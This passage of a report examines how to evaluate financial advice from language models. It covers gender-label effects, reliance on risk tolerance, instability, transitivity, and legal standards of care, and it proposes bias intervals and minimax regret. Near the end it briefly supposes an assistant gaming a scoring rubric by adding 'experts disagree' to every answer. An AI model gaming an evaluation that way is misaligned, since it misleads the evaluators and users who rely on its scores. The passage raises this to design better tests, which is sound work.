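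Choukhmane and colleagues allowed free-text answers, which then had to be converted into numbers. The recommended percentages in shares had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. To check how much of this came from the conversion, they repeated the conversion on the same text, and the standard deviation fell to 1.6 points. Most of the variation therefore came from the advice itself.

### Changing only a label

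An evaluator can also change one detail that should not matter. Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of their survey messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. This let them separate the effect of the label from the effect of what men and women write. They measured both effects on the percentage of savings that GPT-5.2 recommended for diversified share funds:

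| Difference | Effect on recommended percentage |
|---|---|
| A woman wrote the message, with the label held constant | −0.96 points |
| The label said "woman", with the message held constant | −0.54 points |
| Both | −1.50 points |

About a third of the gap therefore came from the label alone. These figures cover a single year's advice, so they do not show how much of the gap in wealth at age 60 came from the label.

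Women live longer than men on average, so an actuary could reject the assumption that the label should not matter. If a woman expects 21 years of retirement and a man expects 18, she needs about 17% more savings to spend the same amount each year, ignoring investment returns. This is a good reason to tell her to save more, but a weaker reason to recommend fewer shares, since many advisers recommend more shares for longer periods. The "woman" label did not raise GPT-5.2's recommended saving rate; the estimated effect was a fall of 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Longer life expectancy therefore does not explain the model's behaviour well.

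Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may have used gender as a clue to clients' taste for risk or job security, or may have repeated a stereotype. They call gender a coarse signal and think a model should ideally state any such inference. That seems right, since the client can then correct it.

In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended less cautious portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men, while the other two models showed no detectable difference. The prompts stated each client's risk tolerance, so the models did not need to infer it from gender, but gender could still be a clue to life expectancy. The paper treats gender as a protected characteristic that should not affect a portfolio, but says the effect could be anything from "defensible actuarial inference" to a stereotype.

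Racial labels had no detectable effect on the advice in the experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues. They caution that developers may have trained models to ignore explicit statements such as "I am Black", while names or dialect could still affect the advice. For a test that almost nobody could reject, an evaluator could vary a detail with no plausible financial relevance, such as the client's favourite colour.

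### Measuring which facts matter

Advice should also change when relevant facts change. Ross and Lo tested whether LLMs take account of a client's whole situation or rely on one or two facts. Their method has four steps:

1. They invented 1,000 clients who varied in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance, investment period and other characteristics. They kept these characteristics almost uncorrelated, so that the effect of age, for example, would not be confused with the effect of savings.
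2. They asked four GPT models to divide each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.
3. For each type of asset, they fitted a surrogate model, a simpler statistical model that predicts the LLM's recommendation from the facts about the client. They checked how well it predicted, because a surrogate that predicts badly reveals little about the LLM.
4. They calculated how much each fact contributed to the predictions and combined the contributions into an index of concentration.

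If the contributions are proportions s₁ to sₖ that add up to 1, the index is

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ².

It ranges from 1/k, when all k facts matter equally, to 1, when only one matters. With five facts, it works like this:

| | Contributions | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 20% each | 5 × 0.20² = 0.20 |
| Lopsided | 80%, and 5% for each of the others | 0.80² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65 |

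GPT-4o's recommendations for shares had an index of 0.78. The client's stated risk tolerance contributed 88% of the predictive weight. Since 0.88² is already about 0.78, the other facts added almost nothing to the index.

Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the predictive weight across most models, while GPT-5.4 spread its weight more widely. Their detailed results fit that range for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, but are lower for the other two:

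| Weight on risk tolerance | Shares | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% |

Some financial economists could reject this test. In the mean-variance formula, expected returns and covariances are the same for everyone, and only risk aversion describes the client. An adviser who followed the formula perfectly would therefore score 1, the worst possible result. Ross and Lo acknowledge that Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance in a study of 32 LLMs and considered it broadly appropriate. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* also counts heavy use of risk tolerance in the models' favour.

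Ross and Lo base their criticism on suitability rules, which require advisers to consider a client's ability to bear losses as well as their willingness. A client who enjoys risk but needs the money next year for a house deposit should probably not hold mostly shares. This is a good reason not to ignore the other facts, but it does not show how much weight each should get.

The lowest possible score is not ideal either, because to get it a model would have to give marital status as much weight as risk tolerance. A high score can be sensible. GPT-4o had an index of 0.70 for tax-advantaged accounts, mainly because its advice depended on whether the client was saving for education. The menu included a college savings plan, which is of little use to clients who are not. An evaluator therefore has to check which fact dominates the advice and decide whether it should.

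A more modest test would be to shorten the investment period and check that the recommended percentage in shares does not rise. Advisers who think the period matters would expect the percentage to fall, and economists who use the simple formula would expect no change, so both groups could accept the test.

### Asking the same client again

Relying on stated risk tolerance is also a problem because people do not describe it consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an American survey in which the same people reported their willingness to take risks in 2007 and again in 2009. The question had four possible answers, and 41% of the 3,712 people chose a different one the second time.

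The researchers described 800 of these households to seven recent LLMs, once with the person's first answer and once with the second, keeping everything else the same. The recommended percentage in shares changed by 10 to 16 points on average, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points for people whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. An evaluator who tested stability only by repeating prompts would have missed most of this variation.

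Bakshi and colleagues say the test "needs no view on what the right advice is". This is true of measuring how much the advice changed, but calling the change too large requires a view about how much the client's preferences changed. The 2008 financial crisis came between the two interviews, so some people's preferences probably did change. However, the models' advice changed by a similar amount in a second test, which used answers people gave six months apart with no crisis in between.

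Classical test theory, a branch of statistics about unreliable measurements, gives one answer to how much the advice should move. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.47, which the researchers take as the proportion of the variation that reflects lasting differences between people. Facts such as age and income predicted 0.21 of the variation. The weight that an adviser should put on the answer, beyond what the facts already predict, is therefore

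(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

If a client claims to be very bold but the facts suggest that the client is moderately cautious, the adviser should move only a third of the way towards "very bold". The researchers estimate that this would make the swings in advice 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller.

When the researchers warned the models that clients' answers were unreliable, the models advised clients who had refused to take any risk to put 22% in shares instead of 4%. A statistician might approve, but someone who thinks clients should decide for themselves could object that the adviser is overruling them. Asking the client to confirm the answer worked better, and both could accept that solution. In a scripted test, one clarifying question reduced the swing caused by a mistaken answer from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a real change.

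### Preferences that contradict each other

Someone who prefers shares to bonds and bonds to cash should also prefer shares to cash. Economists call this transitivity and usually treat it as a requirement of rational choice. In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025) asked people and GPT-4 to compare each pair of these three investments. GPT-4's preferences were transitive 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.4% for people.

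The gap between GPT-4 and people overstates the difference in their consistency. Both could answer "indifferent", but GPT-4 never did. Without that option, three comparisons allow eight patterns of answers, six of which are transitive, so random answers would be transitive 75% of the time. With the option, 13 of the 27 patterns are transitive, so the rate would be 48%. Among people who never answered "indifferent", 95.7% had transitive preferences, 3 points below GPT-4.

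Random slips can also create contradictions. If a model has a fixed ranking of three investments but answers each comparison wrongly 10% of the time, it will appear to contradict itself in 9% of tests. Researchers can allow for this by asking each question many times. One specification in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) requires only that the model choose the higher-ranked option at least half the time. However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that, in nearly all of its tests, models' inconsistencies did not fit random error around a single ranking.

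Some experts reject transitivity as a requirement when a choice involves several criteria. Suppose an adviser compares three funds on return, safety and fees:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Fees | C | A | B |

If the adviser always recommends the fund that wins on two of the three criteria, it recommends A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each recommendation has a reason, but most economists would say the contradiction shows that the rule is faulty. The contradiction alone does not show whether the client would lose money.

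Dominance is harder to reject. Under this test, an adviser should never recommend an option that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Suppose two funds hold the same shares, but one charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.80%. If the shares earn 6% a year, $10,000 grows to about $56,600 after 30 years in the cheaper fund and $45,800 in the other. An evaluator can criticise an assistant for recommending the expensive fund without knowing how much the client should hold in shares.

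The test is seldom this clear, because the expensive fund may come with better service or a tax advantage. It is also easier to dispute if the evaluator compares forecasts instead of known features. For example, the case against a four-share portfolio assumes that every share has the same expected return, which an investor who believes they can pick shares that will do better than others would deny.

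### Tasks with known probabilities

Researchers can also build a task in which they know the right probability. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A "good" stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a "bad" one had a 25% chance. The models did not know which kind of stock they had, but they saw its result after each of six rounds, even when they had chosen the bond.

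If the two kinds are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the stock is good. It depends only on how many more gains than losses the stock has had:

| Gains minus losses | Probability that the stock is good | Average payoff from the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $0.00 |
| 1 | 75% | $2.50 |
| 2 | 90% | $4.00 |
| 3 | 96% | $4.64 |

The models' stated probabilities were close to these values. Almost no expert could reject this part of the test, because the task fixes the odds.

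The right choice is more debatable. An investor who wants the highest average payoff should pick the stock only when gains lead losses by at least two. A cautious investor could still prefer the bond at that point, because the stock has a 30% chance of losing $10. But even the first investor would choose the stock in only about 21% of rounds, and the models chose it in 46%. Only a client who enjoys risk for its own sake would want an adviser to choose the stock that often.

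Zheng also showed the models an unrelated picture before each choice and told them it had nothing to do with the investment. The models were 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the stock after a positive picture than after a negative one, although their stated probabilities barely changed. The newer GPT-5.4 models were less affected. Cautious and bold investors can disagree about when to buy the stock, but neither has a reason to base the choice on an unrelated picture, so this finding applies whatever the client's taste for risk.

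The apparent gap between the models' stated probabilities and their choices may depend partly on the order of the questions. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after showing the picture, the picture affected the stated probability too.

A model that does well on this task can update probabilities correctly when given the odds. But a saver who asks about the next thirty years of share returns needs a forecast, and nobody can give the model the odds for that.

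### Consistently bad advice

An assistant that tells every client to put all their savings into one technology company would pass the tests for repetition, labels and transitivity, because it gives the same answer every time, ignores gender and race, and always ranks that company first. Ross and Lo's index could not be calculated for this assistant, because its advice has no variation for the surrogate model to predict. The assistant would fail a dominance test only if the evaluator could show that some alternative was at least as good in every respect.

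Developers who train a model to pass consistency tests could accidentally encourage a milder version of this behaviour. The easiest way to treat similar clients alike is to give nearly everyone the same portfolio, including clients who need a different one. An evaluator needs a standard for the advice itself to object to the technology company. That standard doesn't have to specify an exact portfolio, since nearly all the standards that financial experts defend would call for spreading the money more widely.

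## Judging advice against a range of defensible standards

Courts judging human advisers often accept more than one standard when the advisers' peers disagree. An evaluator of AI advice can similarly compare the advice with every standard that competent experts can defend, and identify which criticisms hold under all of them.

### How courts treat advisers when experts differ

English courts use a test from a 1957 case, *Bolam*, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. A practice can pass even if only a minority of doctors follow it, according to *Critical care and the law*. The patient in *Bolam* had received electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and the convulsions caused severe injuries. The defendants won because acceptable practice varied at the time, according to Berz (2026) in *Medical negligence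 in the age of statistically superior AI*.

The House of Lords set a limit on this test in *Bolitho* (1997). A judge can reject the experts' opinion if it has no logical basis, for example because they never weighed the risks of a practice against its benefits. But according to Mulheron's *Ten years on* (2026), judges may not decide which of two logical opinions is better.

Some American states protect a doctor who follows a "respectable minority" of the profession, while others also consider the minority's size. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a patient had suffered nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet, and experts disagreed about whether the technique was acceptable. The trial judge told jurors that the support of a "reputable and respected" body of experts was enough. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ordered a new trial because the surgeon also needed the support of a "considerable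 number" of such experts. The court declined to give a figure, but said that the number could be less than a majority and that a small minority was not enough.

The Pennsylvania rule does not cover disagreements about diagnosis, a limit that matters for AI evaluation. *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, a 1993 law journal note, describes a case in which a child died of pneumonia after a doctor had diagnosed a milder infection. An appeal court held that the rule did not apply, because the experts disagreed about the diagnosis and not the treatment. One reason to separate the two is that a child either has pneumonia or does not, whereas two treatments can both be reasonable. English law applies the Bolam test to diagnosis as well as treatment.

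In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers whose summaries of the law influence American courts, approved a new standard for medical negligence. It requires the care that similar providers would regard as competent in the circumstances. According to UNLV Law's *Chapter 4.B.1*, customary practice informs that judgment but does not determine it. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) explains that, under the Institute's approach, a doctor can cite a guideline as evidence of good care, but a patient cannot use a departure from it to prove negligence. Berz says that English courts, by contrast, may infer negligence if a doctor departs from a guideline without explanation.

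Investment law puts more weight on how an adviser reached a decision than on how it turned out. Under the prudent investor rule, which most American states have adopted, courts judge a trustee's decision by the circumstances at the time, not by hindsight. They look at the portfolio as a whole and normally expect it to be diversified. A trustee who put everything into a single company on a friend's tip has probably broken the rule, even if the share price triples. A trustee may have complied fully despite losing money in a crash if they researched the options and spread the money widely.

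An evaluator can easily adopt the ban on hindsight, but judging the process is harder with an LLM because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the recommendation. Ross and Lo's suitability test avoids this problem by looking at which facts change the advice.

### The danger of protecting common practice

The main objection to these tests is that a whole profession can be wrong. Peters (2024), who advised the drafters of the American Law Institute's standard, quotes Judge Learned Hand's warning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Berz adds that a test based only on custom discourages improvement. Under such a test, a doctor is safe using the old method but risks being sued if something goes wrong with a better one.

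The best-known attempt to override custom is *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case from Washington state. A 32-year-old woman went blind from glaucoma that her doctors had not tested for. Eye specialists did not routinely screen people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The court found the doctors negligent anyway. Whether it is worthwhile to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one case depends on the cost of the test, the harm from false alarms and the value of saving someone's sight. According to the Institute's commentary, the decision has been widely criticised.

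The objection is more serious for evaluators than for courts. A court decides whether an adviser should pay for a harm, so it makes sense to set a minimum standard and give the adviser some benefit of the doubt. An evaluator usually wants to know whether the advice is good. Kaul and Khurshid warn that an AI model that relies on guidelines may give answers that are "merely defensible rather than accurate". So an evaluator should not treat advice as good just because some expert would defend it.

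### Bias as an interval

The admissible set for a question contains the standards that competent experts can defend. The advice has a separate bias relative to each standard in the set, and the bias interval runs from the lowest of these biases to the highest. Advice counts as biased only if the whole interval lies on one side of zero, meaning the advice is too high under every admissible standard or too low under every one.

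Suppose three experts advise a client whose risk aversion (γ) is 3. They agree that share returns have a standard deviation of 16%, but they expect shares to earn 4.6%, 6.5% and 7.7% a year more than cash. The mean-variance formula divides each forecast by 3 × 0.16², or 0.0768, so the ideal share holdings are about 60%, 85% and 100% of the portfolio.

| Average advice | Against 60% | Against 85% | Against 100% | Bias interval | Verdict |
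|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | −35 | −50 | −50 to −10 | Too low |
| 65% | +5 | −20 | −35 | −35 to +5 | None |
| 80% | +20 | −5 | −20 | −20 to +20 | None |
| 110%, using borrowed money | +50 | +25 | +10 | +10 to +50 | Too high |

"None" means that we can't tell the direction of any error because the experts disagree. GPT-5.2's average of about 65% in the life cycle study would get no verdict either, because it was too high under one plausible forecast and too low under another.

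The average advice is itself an estimate. If ten answers average 57%, with the 6.5-point standard deviation found in that study, the standard error is about 2 points, so the 3-point shortfall from the lowest standard could easily be due to chance. If forty answers had the same average, the standard error would be about 1 point, and it would be fairly safe to conclude that the advice is too low.

An evaluator also has to apply each standard to all of the answers, instead of excusing each answer with whichever standard fits it. Suppose an assistant recommends 100% in shares to every man and 60% to every woman with the same finances. Each figure is one expert's ideal, so neither looks wrong by itself. But if each expert would give men and women the same portfolio, the standard cancels out of the comparison:

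(100 − s) − (60 − s) = 40.

The gap is 40 points whichever expert is right. Therefore, experts who disagree widely about the correct portfolio can still agree on how unequally an assistant treats two groups.

### What the errors cost

The bias interval shows the direction of an error but not how much it matters. If an expert's forecast μ is correct, a client who puts a proportion w in shares gets a certainty-equivalent return above cash of

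wμ − (γσ²/2)w²,

where σ is the standard deviation. The ideal holding is w* = μ/(γσ²). Subtracting the client's return from the return at w* gives the yearly loss:

(γσ²/2)(w − w*)² = 0.0384(w − w*)².

This loss is the regret, meaning how much worse the advice does under a standard than the best advice under that standard.

| Advice | Regret if 60% is ideal | Regret if 85% is ideal | Regret if 100% is ideal | Largest regret |
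|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.15% | 0.78% | 1.38% | 1.38% |
| 50% | 0.04% | 0.47% | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| 60% | 0.00% | 0.24% | 0.61% | 0.61% |
| 70% | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| **80%** | **0.15%** | **0.01%** | **0.15%** | **0.15%** |
| 85% | 0.24% | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.24% |
| 90% | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.35% |
| 100% | 0.61% | 0.09% | 0.00% | 0.61% |

The minimax-regret choice is the one whose largest regret is smallest, which here is 80%. On savings of $100,000, it loses at most about $150 a year, while 60% or 100% could lose about $610. None of the three experts would recommend exactly 80%, but it is a sensible hedge for a client who doesn't know which of them to believe. A client who cared only about the worst possible result would choose 60%, the best response to the lowest forecast, whereas minimax regret also counts missed gains.

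Regret helps an evaluator interpret borderline verdicts. Under the bias interval, advice of 60% gets no verdict and advice of 58% is "too low", but the largest regret rises only from 0.61% to 0.68%. Reporting only the verdict would make this small difference look important.

Following the wrong extreme forecast costs an investor 0.61% a year. Holding everything in a share fund that charges 0.80% instead of 0.05% costs 0.75% a year, whichever forecast is right. An evaluator could therefore learn more from checking fees than from trying to settle which forecast is right.

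These figures depend on the experts agreeing about volatility. If the most pessimistic expert expected a standard deviation of 20%, that expert's ideal would fall from 60% to 38%, and the minimax-regret choice would fall to about 66%.

### Combining the standards

The bias interval is based on unanimity, the rule that a criticism counts only if it holds under every standard. This rules out advice of 50%, because all three experts would prefer 60%, but it does not determine whether 60% or 100% is better.

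An evaluator who wants a single answer can weight each standard by credence, the probability that it is the right one. In this example the regrets are equally steep on both sides of every ideal, so the choice with the lowest expected regret is the weighted average of the ideals. That average is about 82% with equal credences and about 72% with credences of 60%, 30% and 10%, starting with the most pessimistic expert. Minimax regret needs no credences, so it is useful when nobody has a good basis for them.

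Adding experts affects the three methods differently:

| Method | Original three experts | Plus one who would hold no shares | Plus four more who would hold 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: advice it cannot fault | 60–100% | 0–100% | 60–100% |
| Equal weights: best advice | 82% | 61% | 92% |
| Minimax regret: best advice | 80% | 50% | 80% |

A single extreme expert can make the unanimity rule unusable and move the minimax-regret choice by 30 percentage points. Weighting the experts' views can reduce this influence, but only if the weights reflect how credible each view is. If the expert who would hold no shares gets a credence of 2%, the weighted average falls only from 82% to 80%.

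Equal weights, by contrast, are vulnerable to a group of experts who share a view. The four extra experts might all have learned the same forecast from the same textbook. If so, they add no more evidence than the guru's followers do in Goldman's example, yet they still move the weighted average by 10 points. They don't affect the other two methods, which depend only on the extremes.

### When the standards have different goals

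The three share experts want the same thing for the client and differ only about the facts, so their regrets are in the same units. Weighting is much harder when standards have different goals. Suppose one adviser judges a retirement plan by the income it provides, and another by the chance that the client runs out of money. The figures are invented:

| Plan | Yearly income given up | Chance of running out of money |
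|---|---|---|
| Spend more | $0 | 12% |
| Spend less | $3,000 | 5% |

An evaluator who gives each standard a credence of 50% still cannot combine them without deciding how much income is worth giving up to avoid one percentage point of risk. At $1,000 a point, the extra 7 points of risk are equivalent to $7,000 and spending less is better, but at $200 a point they are equivalent to $1,400 and spending more is better. Neither standard supplies this exchange rate. Minimax regret also requires an exchange rate, because it compares the largest regret under one standard with the largest under the other.

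Philosophers call this problem normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about which theory of what one ought to do is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend weighting each theory by one's credence in it when the theories' scores are comparable. If the theories only rank the options, the three recommend a Borda count, in which an option earns points for each option it beats. If differences between a theory's scores are meaningful but the theories share no unit, they recommend rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance.

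Rescaling gives the theories equal influence, but the result can depend on which options the evaluator includes. With only the two plans above and equal credences, the rescaled scores tie. If the evaluator adds a plan to gamble the savings, which gives up $1,500 of yearly income on average and has a 95% chance of running out of money, spending more now wins easily. Nobody would choose the gambling plan, but including it stretches the risk scale so far that the gap between 12% and 5% becomes tiny.

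Another approach is to follow the theory with the highest credence. This avoids comparing the theories' scores, but it lets a theory with 51% credence override one with 49%, even when the choice hardly matters under the first and matters enormously under the second.

Requiring unanimity avoids having to weigh a gain by one standard against a loss by another. For example, a plan that gave up $4,000 of income and still had a 12% chance of running out of money would be worse by both standards than spending less. However, requiring unanimity leaves the two original plans unranked.

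When the disagreement is about the client's own goals, the assistant can often ask the client. Suppose everyone accepts the middle forecast of 6.5%. A client with γ = 3 should hold 85% in shares, and one with γ = 6 should hold 42%. Giving the more cautious client the 85% portfolio costs about 1.4% a year, more than twice the cost of following the wrong extreme forecast in the earlier example. People describe their tolerance for risk unreliably, so the assistant may need to confirm the answer.

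### Who decides what enters the set

The evaluator's choice of standards largely determines the verdict, and the most extreme standards matter most. In the share example, adding a fourth expert whose ideal was 75% would change neither the bias interval nor the minimax-regret choice. Adding an expert whose ideal was 0% would mean that no advice between 0% and 100% could be called biased. A company that sold cash accounts would have a reason to promote that standard.

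The legal tests suggest ways to keep out fringe views. Pennsylvania's "considerable number" rule would exclude a lone expert, but it could also exclude a new, correct view. The all-share portfolio for retirement savers, for instance, might pass as the view of a respectable minority but fail the Pennsylvania test. Bolitho's requirement of a logical basis is fairer to new ideas, but somebody has to understand the reasoning well enough to judge it. One workable compromise would be to admit a standard that has substantial professional support or strong published evidence, unless its defenders cannot answer a basic objection.

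Judges disagree about who should apply such a test. In *Jones v. Chidester*, most of the court left it to the jury to decide whether two legitimate schools of thought existed, but one judge objected that the trial judge should decide this. In English law, who decides depends on the question. Mulheron explains that professional opinion determines which treatments are reasonable and how large their risks are, while the court decides which risks a patient would consider significant. An evaluator could similarly let experts decide which forecasts are credible and clients decide which goals count.

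A standard also has to fit the user's circumstances. Mulheron describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that learned from a single hospital in New York. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that its drug recommendations leaned towards American practice, whereas Taiwanese patients regularly receive lower doses to limit side effects. If the admissible set includes both countries' practices, there is no verdict on the American dose. If it includes only practices suitable for patients in Taiwan, the system's doses are too high. The American Law Institute's standard similarly considers the patient's condition, the medical knowledge of the time and the resources available.

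Alkhanishvili and colleagues used a small admissible set in their 2026 study of dental antibiotics. In two of their 20 cases, the official sources differed, once about which drug to give a patient with a penicillin allergy and once about a preventive dose. The answer key accepted either source's answer. In a third case, an infection threatened the patient's airway, and the key accepted any plausible antibiotic as long as the answer called for an emergency transfer. This is sensible because the transfer is the most important part of the answer and is not in dispute.

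The same study shows why changes to a set should be recorded publicly. Before scoring the answers, the researchers widened the accepted length of treatment in two cases from three days to a range of three to five days. After scoring, they changed it back because the source did not support the wider range. The correction was reasonable, but a change made after seeing the answers can also favour a preferred result. The researchers had registered their plan in advance and published a log of the changes, so readers can check what was changed and when.

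An evaluator can show how much the verdict depends on each standard by removing the standards one at a time. With the original three experts, advice to hold 50% in shares is too low whichever expert is removed. With the fourth expert, who would hold no shares, the same advice gets no verdict, but removing that expert restores the verdict that it is too low. The evaluator can then report that the advice is too low under every standard but one, and explain who defends the exception so that readers can decide whether to take it seriously.

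### Credit for saying that experts disagree

An assistant that recommends holding 80% in shares could also tell the client that credible forecasts support anything from 60% to 100%. The law on medical consent is a guide to when this kind of disclosure matters.

In *Montgomery* (2015), an obstetrician did not tell a diabetic woman about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Other doctors supported this silence, arguing that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean section. The baby was severely injured. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about reasonable alternatives, and about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. The choice of standard decided the case, because the Bolam test would have excused the doctor.

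The duty to tell patients about alternative treatments has limits. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2023) concerned a man who died after a cardiologist decided against giving him anti-inflammatory drugs. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision, so the court held that she did not have to mention them. The court gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor reasonably considers four suitable. The doctor must explain the advantages and disadvantages of those four but need not mention the other six, even if other doctors would recommend some of them.

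Critics say this lets doctors filter patients' choices. Mulheron defends the decision, partly because a duty to mention every possible treatment would make consultations confusing. An AI model can look up rival opinions faster than a doctor can in a short appointment, so there is less excuse for its advice to overlook them. But too many options can overwhelm its users as easily as a doctor's patients.

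The *Montgomery* test could therefore serve as a scoring rule that gives credit for mentioning a disagreement a reasonable user would consider significant. A dispute over whether to hold 60% or 100% in shares qualifies, but one over 84% or 86% does not, because following the wrong expert would cost about $1.50 a year on $100,000.

Some recent evaluations come close to scoring whether an assistant tells users that experts disagree. HealthBench gives credit for expressing uncertainty, but an assistant can do that without mentioning the disagreement. Alkhanishvili and colleagues recorded whether each answer deferred to local guidance, but did not count it towards the score. Ross and Lo had AI judges compare the reasons that GPT models gave for their portfolios on four qualities: use of current market information, specificity, relevance to the client and depth. An explanation of why advisers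 disagree might count as depth, but it was not scored separately, and a judge looking for specificity could prefer an answer that sounded more certain.

A rubric for contested questions might give one point each for:

- stating that experts disagree, and roughly how far apart they are;
- explaining whether they disagree about facts or goals;
- still giving a recommendation that the user can act on.

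The last point matters because an assistant could otherwise score well by listing opinions and leaving the user no better off. (Keeping the whole distribution of a panel's answers, as some benchmarks do, would let an evaluator check the claimed range.)

The evaluator also needs questions on which experts agree. If the test contained only contested questions, an assistant could earn the first point every time by adding "experts disagree" to every answer. If half the questions are settled and a false claim of disagreement loses a point, an assistant that always adds the phrase gains nothing overall, while one that can tell the two kinds of question apart keeps the points it earns on the contested ones.
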